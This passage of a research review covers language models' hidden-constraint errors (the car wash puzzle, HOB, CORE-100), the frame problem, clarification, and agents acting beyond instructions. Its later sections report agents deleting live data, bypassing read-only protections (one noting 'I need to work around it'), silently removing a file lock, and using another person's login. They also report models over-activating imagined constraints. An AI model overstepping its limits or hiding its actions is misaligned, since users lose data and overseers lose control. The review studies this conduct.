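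The scores also reflect only the answer a model favors at first, which can differ from the answer it would write. The researchers attached the word "Final" to the end of each request and immediately read off the probabilities of the two answers, so the models wrote no reasoning. This may be why GPT-OSS-20B appears to favor walking 100 kilometers for coffee, and why GPT-OSS-120B does so well here although it chose "drive" in only one of Wunderlich's ten runs.

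The same researchers also hid parts of the request. Hiding or changing the distance moved every model toward driving, while changing the goal had smaller and less consistent effects. On the project page for an earlier version of the study, they reported that distance had 9 to 38 times as much influence as the goal. In the revised paper, Li and colleagues treat this result as only a rough indication, because the ratio depended heavily on what replaced the missing words. With vaguer replacements, it could be as low as 1.2 for the same models.

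Other hidden constraints had a stronger effect. When the request was about getting a large purchase home, four of the six models tested chose a workable method at every distance. Short distances that make walking attractive therefore don't always lead to as many errors as in the car wash question.

### Five kinds of hidden constraint

To find out how widespread the problem was, Li and colleagues wrote the Heuristic Override Benchmark (HOB), a set of 500 requests. Each pairs a tempting cue, such as a short distance or a low price, with one of five kinds of constraint. A presence constraint requires an object to be at the destination, as the car has to be at the car wash. A capability constraint applies when the method can't do the job, such as carrying a sofa on foot. The other three kinds apply when a request assumes something invalid (driving on a flat tire), asks for a service the place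 doesn't offer (tire repair at an ordinary gas station), or overlooks a step or a closing time.

Fourteen models answered every request ten times in their own words, and another language model graded the answers. On the 142 basic requests in which a constraint applied, the models were right 84.2% of the time on average. They were right only 61.5% of the time on presence constraints, compared with 82% to 93% on the other four kinds. Presence constraints were the hardest kind for 12 of the 14 models. GPT-5.4 scored about 61% on them, and Llama 4 Scout scored 29%.

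The researchers also wrote versions of 19 scenarios with a strong, medium or weak cue, keeping the constraint and the right answer the same. In one scenario, the car wash was 50 meters from the front door, a ten-minute walk away or about two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% with the strong cue to 76.1% with the medium cue and 84.3% with the weak cue, which fits the gradual effect of distance in the first experiment.

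HOB is less useful for measuring over-activation. Accuracy averaged 73.9% when the constraint was absent, but those versions often differed from the originals in several ways at once, and by about ten words in length. Of 100 pairs the researchers checked, only 4 met their later standard for a minimal change.

### A hundred matched pairs

For CORE-100, their most careful test, Li and colleagues rewrote the scenarios so that changing a few words at most, such as replacing a couch with a lamp, removed the constraint. Five people judged each version, and a scenario qualified only if at least four agreed on the better action. Two others compared the versions side by side to check that nothing else important had changed. Of 141 candidates, 100 were kept. The researchers fixed the scenarios before testing any models on them and registered their main analysis in advance.

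Ten models then chose between two labeled actions, seven times for each version. All ten over-activated more often than they missed a constraint. Some of the results were:

| | Chose the constrained action when it was needed (p_A) | Chose it when it was not (p_R) | Selectivity (S) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.99 | 0.12 | 0.876 |
| Human raters | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.867 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.826 |
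| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 0.18 | 0.816 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.94 | 0.23 | 0.714 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.92 | 0.31 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.410 |

Claude Opus 4.6 never missed a constraint, so it would rank first by ordinary accuracy. It ranks fourth in selectivity because in 18% of trials it acted on a constraint that was absent. These errors mostly recurred in the same scenarios. In 19 of the 100 scenarios, it usually chose the same action whether or not the constraint was present.

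Nine of the ten models were less selective than the raters, but the gap is uncertain for the best of them. The margin of error for DeepSeek V4 Pro runs from 0.82 to 0.92, which includes the raters' score of 0.867, as do the margins for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. The raters also had an advantage, because scenarios were kept only if at least four out of five raters agreed on both versions, so their selectivity could not fall below 0.6. A new group of people would probably score lower, but that might not close the gap with GPT-5.4 and Llama 4 Scout, which are much further behind.

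Splitting the results by kind of constraint separates the two errors:

| Kind of constraint | HOB: right when it applied | CORE-100: right when it applied | CORE-100: over-activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presence | 61.5% | 72.9% | 18.8% |
| Capability | 91.0% | 92.3% | 20.6% |
| Invalid assumption | 93.3% | 99.5% | 21.5% |
| Service not offered | 83.9% | 99.6% | 21.4% |
| Missed step or time | 81.7% | 99.7% | 28.0% |

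Over-activation occurs at similar rates across constraint types, but the constraints that models miss are mostly presence constraints. When a user asked whether to walk or drive across the street to have new tires put on their car, the models chose driving only 46% of the time on average. The two hardest kinds of request in CORE-100 both involve moving physical things, where Dreyfus's view would suggest that models have trouble.

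Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro caught all of the presence constraints, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.5 caught 96%, and GPT-5.4 caught 47%. Li and colleagues write that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem, which is true of GPT-5.4 but too broad for the whole group. However, there were only 16 such scenarios, and some models may have learned from online discussion of the original puzzle. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 81% on presence constraints in HOB, where it had to write its own answer. Its perfect score may therefore be partly due to choosing between two labeled actions, or to the different scenarios.

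Selectivity weights both errors equally, but one may be worse in practice. A person who drives 50 meters to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, while one who walks there to get the car washed has to go back for the car. Selectivity may therefore understate how useful a cautious model is. But caution can also waste money, since a model that assumes a lamp is too heavy to carry might recommend hiring a van.

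Other limits apply to all the CORE-100 results. The test is in English, and Claude drafted the scenarios, although people decided which answers were right. The researchers collected the models' answers in July 2026, so the results don't cover models released after that.

### Prompts that seem to help

Telling a model to think about the situation might help it use a fact that it has but would otherwise overlook. Jo's pilot study gave some support for this, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recommended driving once Jo told it to write down its situation and task first. However, Jo tested only the request in which driving was right, so the instruction may just have made the model more likely to recommend driving in general.

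Li and colleagues tested three instructions on four models, using both versions of each CORE-100 scenario. One instruction told the model to think step by step, a second to list the conditions the goal required, and a third to break the goal into steps or resources. Six of the 12 estimated effects were negative. Only one improvement survived correction for multiple tests, a 0.04 rise in selectivity when DeepSeek R1, already one of the most selective models, was told to break down the goal.

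Telling GPT-5.4 to list the conditions made it over-activate in about 5% more of the trials but hardly changed its accuracy when a constraint applied, so that accuracy alone would not have revealed the harm. Another instruction, to imagine that the most important resource or place was unavailable, cut DeepSeek R1's selectivity from 0.84 to about 0.53, because its rate of over-activation rose from about 12% to about 43%.

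The earlier project page recommended instructing models to list conditions, as a free fix worth 6 to 9 percentage points on weaker models. The revised paper breaks down that gain by whether the constraint applied. For Llama 4 Scout, the share of requests it got right in all ten runs rose from 28% to 58% when the constraint was absent, but fell from 67% to 57% when it applied, which was the case the instruction was supposed to improve. For GPT-5.4, both figures rose on HOB, but its selectivity on CORE-100 fell slightly. The two tests differ in format and grading, so the reason for the disagreement isn't clear.

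Language models can make the same mistake when they grade answers. Li and colleagues had GPT-5.4 grade a set of answers, using a note that described the constraint in the active version. It marked 95 of 96 correct answers to the removed versions as wrong. Without the note, it graded every answer correctly. A test of over-activation can therefore give false results if its grader over-activates too.

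The researchers tried only a few instructions, with one wording of each, so these findings count against those instructions rather than prompting in general. They also did not vary how long the models could reason before answering.

### Irrelevant details

Researchers have often tested whether models ignore irrelevant facts by adding such facts to problems that already contain everything needed to solve them. One example is Freda Shi and colleagues' 2023 paper, *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*.

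CORE-100 includes a small test of whether irrelevant details distract models. For each active scenario, Li and colleagues wrote one version with an added clause that stated the constraint, such as that the couch was far too heavy to carry. In another version, a clause of similar length and form gave an irrelevant detail, such as that the couch had a light gray cover. The irrelevant clause hardly affected any of the ten models, and the largest drop in accuracy was about two percentage points.

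Stating the constraint helped the models that tended to miss it, raising accuracy by 16 points for Llama 4 Scout and 12 for GPT-OSS-120B compared with the irrelevant clause. With the constraint stated, every model chose correctly in at least 95% of trials. The models could evidently use these facts when given them, so most of their errors came from failing to consider them unprompted.

The gray cover is easy to ignore because nobody would consider it a reason to carry a couch or hire help. The 50-meter distance in the car wash question is just as irrelevant to the right answer, but a short distance is normally a good reason to walk. HOB's strong and weak cues, which changed accuracy by 14 points, come closer to testing this kind of distraction. The results suggest that newer models are good at ignoring details that have nothing to do with the decision, but much worse at ignoring details that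 would usually settle it.

### Choosing from a list of facts

Oka (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models on the Frame and Symbol Grounding Problems*, tried to test the relevance problem directly. The model plays a city guide and receives a list of ten facts, including a broken-down car on the street, children playing in a square, an apartment building that could collapse at any moment, delayed trains and mimosa in bloom. A visitor wants to go to the library, and the model has to decide which facts are relevant to the route and then suggest one. It also has to adapt when the way past the café is closed and when the visitor decides to take a train to a museum afterward.

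Oka gave this prompt five times each to 12 models, one of them in two versions. Answers could earn up to 60 points for qualities such as selecting relevant information and adapting to the changes. OpenAI's o3 averaged 53.6, ChatGPT-4o 47.0, Gemini 2.0 Flash 44.6 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 41.0. Small open models scored between 0 and 28. Oka concludes that some models may be acquiring the capacities needed to respond well to the frame problem.

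Oka's prompt is too easy a test to support that conclusion because it lists the candidate facts, so the model doesn't have to search everything it has learned for the one that matters. Even Dennett's third robot could have labeled ten facts in time. The instruction to sort facts by relevance also tells the model what kind of thinking to do, which the car wash question does not.

The museum is the best part of the test because the model has to revise a judgment when the purpose changes. The train delays don't matter to someone walking to the library, but they do once the visitor plans to take a train. However, the scores don't isolate this step. The prompt also doesn't include the library's location or how any of the places are connected, so no route can be shown to be correct.

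ChatGPT-4o, one of the models tested, scored the answers. Oka hid the models' names from it, but a model may still favor answers that resemble its own. The study had no human graders or human answers for comparison, so the scores can't show how close the models came to people. They suggest that, in 2025, the larger commercial models produced much more coherent answers than the small open ones.

### Keeping track of what an action changes

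Even when a request supplies all the background, a model has to work out what an action changes and what it leaves unchanged. This is the everyday counterpart of the logical frame problem. Wu and Liu (2025) studied it in *ProRAC*, using small artificial worlds of blocks, trucks and crates. The model receives a starting situation and a series of actions, then answers a question about the result.

Their method, ProRAC, divides the work into separate requests to a language model:

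1. The model extracts the starting situation, the actions and the question from the text.
2. For each action, it checks whether the action is possible and then writes out the new state of every object.
3. It compares the final state with the question.

At each action, the model also receives a description of the world's rules, which a person wrote in ordinary English. The description gives the conditions and effects of every action, so the method doesn't test whether a model can supply them from its own background knowledge.

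Wu and Liu tested the new method with GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-V3. On problems with at most five actions in a world of blocks, all three models reached 100% on every task, compared with 89% to 97% for GPT-4o when it answered directly. The gains were sometimes much larger on problems with up to 19 actions. In a world called Mystery, DeepSeek-V3's accuracy on questions about the effects of actions rose from 52% to 100%, although two worked examples without the new method had raised it to 91%.

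The method did not always help. GPT-4o got worse at describing the complete state in a world with many connected locations, falling from 80% to 53%, and GPT-4o-mini often did worse with the method than without it. Writing out every object's state after every action gives a model many chances to make an error that later steps build on. The scores are also somewhat uncertain, because Wu and Liu found wrong answers in the longer benchmark's official key and corrected the ones they noticed.

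The mistakes resemble the three old problems from logic. Sometimes the model changed an object that the action did not affect, or left an object unchanged when it should have changed. Sometimes it missed an indirect effect, such as failing to record that a block had nothing on it after the block on top was moved to the table. Models also added conditions that were not in the rules and then classified a possible action as impossible. GPT-4o-mini did this most, and the error looks much like over-activation.

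Wu and Liu take these mistakes as evidence that the frame problem and related problems remain serious obstacles for language models. The mistakes do resemble the frame problem, but they have a different cause. McCarthy and Hayes needed a way to state that most things stay as they are. A language model can follow that assumption without anyone stating it. In these tests it usually did, but not reliably, whereas a program using Reiter's axioms would never lose track of a block.

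## Asking, assuming and acting on incomplete requests, 2016 to 2026

People who lack part of the background of a request can ask for it. The tests of hidden constraints mostly required an immediate answer, but an assistant in real use can also ask the user a question, look something up, or act on an assumption.

Philosophers of language use the term "common ground" for the information that people in a conversation presume they share. Much of the theory comes from Robert Stalnaker, who treated an assertion as a proposal to add something to the common ground. Sterken and Kirkpatrick (2025), in *Conversational Alignment With Artificial Intelligence in Context*, give the example of two people deciding where to eat. "We should go there" makes no sense as an opening remark, but it makes sense after one of them has praised a restaurant called Lao Ma Spicy. When people find they have presumed different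 things, they repair the common ground with a correction, such as "Oops, I meant next Friday," or with a question.

Schutz's idea of interchangeable standpoints covers what strangers take for granted before either speaks, while common ground also includes what the conversation has added. If the assistant and the person asking about the car wash assume different things about where the car is, a single question can resolve the difference.

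Sterken and Kirkpatrick list eleven requirements for an assistant that handles context as people do. Several concern repairing misunderstandings. The assistant should point them out and ask the user to resolve them, and it should accept a correction without making the user start again. Users should also be able to check what the assistant has assumed about the context.

Sterken and Kirkpatrick suspect that the design of current models prevents them from fully meeting these requirements. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so the beginning of a long conversation may drop out, along with anything the user established there. A summary can preserve some of it but loses detail. If the whole history is kept, the model receives it as one string of text and may confuse a question about a software bug with a later one about a bill. Sterken and Kirkpatrick argue from how the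 models work and do not test how often such confusion occurs. Their argument also applies mainly to long conversations. The car wash request is two sentences long, so the chatbots that got it wrong had not lost any of the text.

### When a question is worth asking

An assistant that asked about every assumption would be unbearable, as Garfinkel's students found when they asked people to explain ordinary remarks. A simple rule weighs the question against the mistake it might prevent. Let p be the chance that the assistant's best guess is wrong, H the harm a wrong guess would do, and c the cost of interrupting the user. The assistant should ask if

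p × H > c

Suppose there is a 1% chance that the asker's car is already at the car wash, and a wrong answer would waste five minutes. The expected loss is three seconds, which is less than the time it takes to read and answer a question, so the assistant should just say "drive." Suppose instead that a user tells an assistant to delete "the old backup," and two files fit the description. The assistant is 90% sure which one the user means, but deleting the other would destroy 20 hours of work. The expected loss is two hours, so a question that takes two minutes is worthwhile. With these stakes, the assistant should ask unless it is more than 99.8% sure.

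The rule assumes that the answer would remove all doubt. If the answer only lowered the chance of a mistake from 10% to 4%, asking would save 72 minutes on average instead of 120. Checking the dates on the two files might remove the doubt without bothering the user.

Estimating p is harder. An assistant that never considers where the car is will not notice that it has guessed, and will act as if p were zero. The rule helps an assistant decide what to do about a gap it has noticed, but does not help it notice the gap, which is the relevance problem again.

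### A simulated driver

*CAR-bench* (Kirmayr, Stappen and André, 2026) tests whether models choose well between acting, checking and asking. The model plays a voice assistant in a car, with 58 tools for tasks such as navigation, charging and vehicle control. Another language model plays the driver, following an instruction the assistant cannot see. The assistant must also obey 19 policies, according to *TRACE* (2026), which uses the same test.

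In the disambiguation tasks, the assistant should resolve the driver's ambiguous request from the information it can reach, and ask the driver only if that fails. For example, a driver might ask to call Anna when there are two Annas in the address book. If the calendar shows a meeting with one of them in ten minutes, the assistant can probably call her, but otherwise it should ask.

Even frontier reasoning models consistently passed fewer than half of these tasks, which Kirmayr and colleagues attribute to the models acting too early. *Policy as Code* (2026) explains that the main score counts a task as passed only if the model passes it in all three runs. A model with a 79% chance of passing each run would pass all three only about 49% of the time. The models may therefore have handled many of these requests correctly on a given attempt, though the stricter score matters to a driver who uses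 the assistant every day. Kirmayr and colleagues first published their results in January 2026, so the figure does not cover models released since.

### Agents with incomplete instructions

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for instance by editing files or running commands. A program called a harness passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results.

For *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted 48 computer tasks and wrote seven versions of each. One version gives complete instructions. Each of the other six leaves the goal, the context (such as which data source to use) or the constraints (such as which files are off limits) vague or missing. They ran five models in four harnesses, three times per version, for a total of 20,160 runs. A run counts as a success if the agent completes the task and obeys the original constraints, even when the instructions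 omit them.

| Instructions | Completed the task | Obeyed the constraints | Both | Both, if someone had answered the agents' questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraint vague | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 36.8% |
| Constraint missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

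Most agents could not finish when the instructions lacked a goal. When a constraint was missing, they finished as often as before but almost always broke it. Nobody answered the agents' questions during the runs, so for the last column Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answers by replacing each run in which an agent asked a question with the same system's average result under complete instructions. By this estimate, answers would recover much of the unfinished work but prevent few violations, because agents seldom ask about unclear constraints.

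The 4.7% figure is a harsh measure. An agent may reasonably open a folder if nobody has told it to stay out, and Huang and colleagues did not test whether people would have guessed the missing constraints. The result is better evidence that agents depend on stated limits than that they judge unstated ones badly. Agents also asked much more often in one harness, NullClaw, than in the other three (26.6% of runs with incomplete instructions, compared with 8.5% to 10.7%).

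Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, also varied how much damage a mistake could do. They wrote 32 versions of an instruction for each of 69 kinds of system maintenance, such as deleting old branches of a project. The versions differ in how clearly they state the action, how precisely they identify its target, and whether a mistake would stay contained or spread to a shared system. A vague version might refer to "the old one" when several objects fit that description. A program compared the system before and after each run, so the scores did not depend on a model's judgment.

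Depending on the model and harness, agents chose a wrong target or did more than necessary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted. Most of the instructions were vague by design, so these are not the rates to expect in ordinary use. Signs that a mistake would do more harm barely reduced how often the agents acted, which is more informative because, under the rule above, they should have been readier to ask. Ji and colleagues had turned off the harness's requests for confirmation, which might have caught some of the mistakes, but the agents could still have stopped to ask.

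### Requirements the user does not know about

Asking the user helps only if the user can supply the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a user whose checkout page keeps timing out and who tells an agent to add a module that retries the payment. The logs show that most of the timed-out payments went through and only the confirmation got lost, so a simple retry would charge customers twice. The user has not noticed this, but a good engineer would find it by reading the logs.

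Such gaps seem to be common. In 100 real coding sessions that Liu and colleagues analyzed, 56% of the first instructions left out something the project turned out to need. The project itself contained enough information for an agent to infer 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

To test whether agents do so, they built 64 software and research tasks, each with five requirements that an agent can discover from the project. The eight strongest models met all five requirements in 61% to 83% of the tasks when given complete instructions, but in only 3% to 28% on the first attempt when given partial ones. Each model's rate fell by between 53 and 67 percentage points. The all-or-nothing score exaggerates this drop, since the share of individual requirements met fell by 23 to 43 points. After each failed attempt, a simulated user reported a visible consequence, such as the double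 charge. By the fourth attempt, the best model met all five requirements in 62.5% of the tasks.

Liu and colleagues examined 100 failed runs, including some by weaker models. In 25, the agent replaced a rule documented in the project with one it had made up. In another 21, the agent ran a test that showed the problem but never fixed it. These agents had access to the relevant fact but did not use it, much like the chatbots that failed to apply the fact that a car has to be at the car wash.

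### Training models to ask useful questions

The preference data that Shaikh and colleagues examined did little to reward asking questions, and several groups have since tried to reward useful questions directly. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) rewards questions that bring out information the assistant did not already have. *SpeakRL* (2025) uses another language model to judge the questions, and reports that its trained models completed more tasks in shorter conversations. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trains models to ask better questions about software tasks.

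*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) bases the reward on how much the user's reply helps. A separate model, which stays fixed during training, estimates the probability of the correct final result with and without the reply:

reward = log p(correct result | conversation with the reply) − log p(correct result | conversation without it)

If a reply raises the probability from 0.2 to 0.6, the reward for the question is log 3, or about 1.10. If the reply raises it only to 0.21, the reward is about 0.05. A separate, fixed model does the scoring because the reward could drift if the model in training did it.

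*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) limits how much the assistant can ask. The training program runs several conversations from the same request and rewards each one for recovering more of what the user wanted than the group did on average. Most of the conversations recover any detail that is easy to guess from the request, so asking about it earns little reward. In one version, the simulated user may lose patience at any time, which should teach the assistant to ask its most valuable questions first. The risk of losing the user penalizes questions, as c does in the rule above.

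Both methods need a known correct result or some other way to score what the assistant recovered. Researchers can supply this for a training exercise, but the user whose payments kept timing out could not have. An agent trained to question the user will not necessarily learn to read the logs.

### Side effects as unstated limits

An agent may also change things that the request did not mention. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, called these negative side effects. They imagined a robot moving a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the designer rewards the robot only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for this, but the robot might also damage the walls or short out a socket, and nobody can list every such mishap. They wrote that the designer really wants the robot to do the task "subject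 to common-sense constraints on the environment."

In a footnote, Amodei and colleagues remark that the problem of avoiding side effects "seems related to the frame problem." The two are alike in that nobody can list everything an action leaves unchanged, or everything it should leave unchanged. But the logical frame problem is about predicting an action's effects, while the side-effects problem is about which effects to avoid. A robot using Reiter's axioms could correctly predict that an action would break the vase and still take it, because nothing in its goal counts against breaking the vase.

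"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) considers a general penalty for changing the environment as one remedy for unwanted side effects. The simplest version measures how far the present state is from the starting state. A robot with this penalty would resist all change, including changes that people make. The designer could instead compare the result with what would have happened if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing is not always harmless, for instance when the robot is holding something heavy. The penalty also depends on how the designer describes the environment, since a spinning fan can be described as constantly changing or as staying the same. Fodor's invented particles raised the same difficulty for the law of inertia.

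*AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) turned the problem into a small puzzle, modeled on the game Sokoban, in which an agent can push a box to a place where it cannot move it back. Neither this agent nor the one in the vase example has any background knowledge of what people value. Language models have at least some, because their training text includes accounts of things like broken vases.

Amodei and colleagues also considered letting a robot ask questions. In their example, an office cleaning robot should throw away stray candy wrappers but set aside stray cellphones. It could ask whether anyone had lost something, though perhaps only rarely. The rule for questions leads to the same conclusion, since a mistake about a wrapper does almost no harm.

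### What agents touch without being asked

A coding agent that tidies up files is a present-day counterpart of the cleaning robot. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents a folder with five files. Two were trash, two belonged to the project, and the fifth looked like an old leftover but contained the only copy of the passwords for a live system. Three of the four agent products they tried deleted that fifth file.

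The full test has 500 such scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In a paired comparison, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt said what it was allowed to touch, but overstepped in 17.1% of runs when the prompt left this out. The choice of product affected the rate of overstepping more than the choice of model. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, which let the model act fairly freely, overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which asks before continuing, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% across products, a wider gap than the largest between models within one product, which was 15.9 percentage points.

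Qu and colleagues put a trap in every scenario, so these rates also overstate how often agents overstep in ordinary use. Deployed agents do overstep, however. Ji and colleagues cite a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS, where an agent working on a test version of a system reportedly deleted the live database and its backups. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) draws on 44 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions. The researchers looked specifically for such cases, so the collection does not show how common they are.

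Researchers also have to decide what counts as overstepping. *OverAct* (2026) tests agents that can reach private data, using requests such as "check my balance," and counts any use of a tool that the user's literal words do not require as overstepping. It concedes that users may sometimes want more. This strict reading makes the test easy to repeat, but it penalizes an agent for supplying unstated background that makes an assistant useful.

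### Failing to see a limit and failing to heed it

An agent that oversteps a limit may not have recognized it, or may have recognized it and gone ahead anyway. Better background knowledge would help only in the first case. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher can state the limit explicitly and see whether the agent still crosses it.

In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) tested agents on continuations of 100 real coding sessions. They cut each session at a natural point. One model then played the user and made up the tools' output, while the model under test acted as the agent. In one scenario, the agent has to edit a file, but the system reports that the file is read-only. Kimi K3, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro each tried to get around the protection in 87 to 94 of the 100 sessions. This result is ambiguous because the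 agents may have taken the error for a fault that the user would want fixed.

Lim and Neo then added a rule to the project's instructions against editing read-only files or changing their permissions. GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so, although no violations in 100 sessions is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Kimi K3 broke the rule in 13 sessions. In one, it described the rule in its written reasoning as "a hard constraint" and continued, "I need to work around it," which is strong evidence that it recognized the limit and ignored it. In another, it changed the file's permissions, reread the rule and then left the file alone, which looks more like a lapse.

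The behavior of the two models that stopped is harder to explain. They may have missed the limit until someone stated it. But in one session without the rule, GPT-5.6 Terra found that the file had a separate lock, removed the lock, and never told the user. It may have recognized the lock as deliberate and treated only written rules as binding. Stating the rule would stop the behavior in either case.

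The other two scenarios produced fewer violations. When the user only asked questions, the agents edited files anyway in 6 to 31 sessions out of 100, though a human checker did not count some edits that affected only comments or notes. The agents used a colleague's login in 1 to 6 sessions out of 100, but this may understate the risk because some never came across the login. Across all three scenarios, about seven in ten sessions received the lowest score for overreach.

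In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). That description could fit a model that didn't recognize its limits or one that recognized and ignored them.

Public evidence can show that an agent disregarded a limit stated in its instructions, especially if its reasoning mentions the limit. When an agent crosses an unstated limit, the evidence cannot yet show whether it failed to infer the limit or inferred it and disregarded it. Researchers might learn more by looking inside the model as it acts, with a probe like the one that detected hidden constraints in GPT-OSS-20B.
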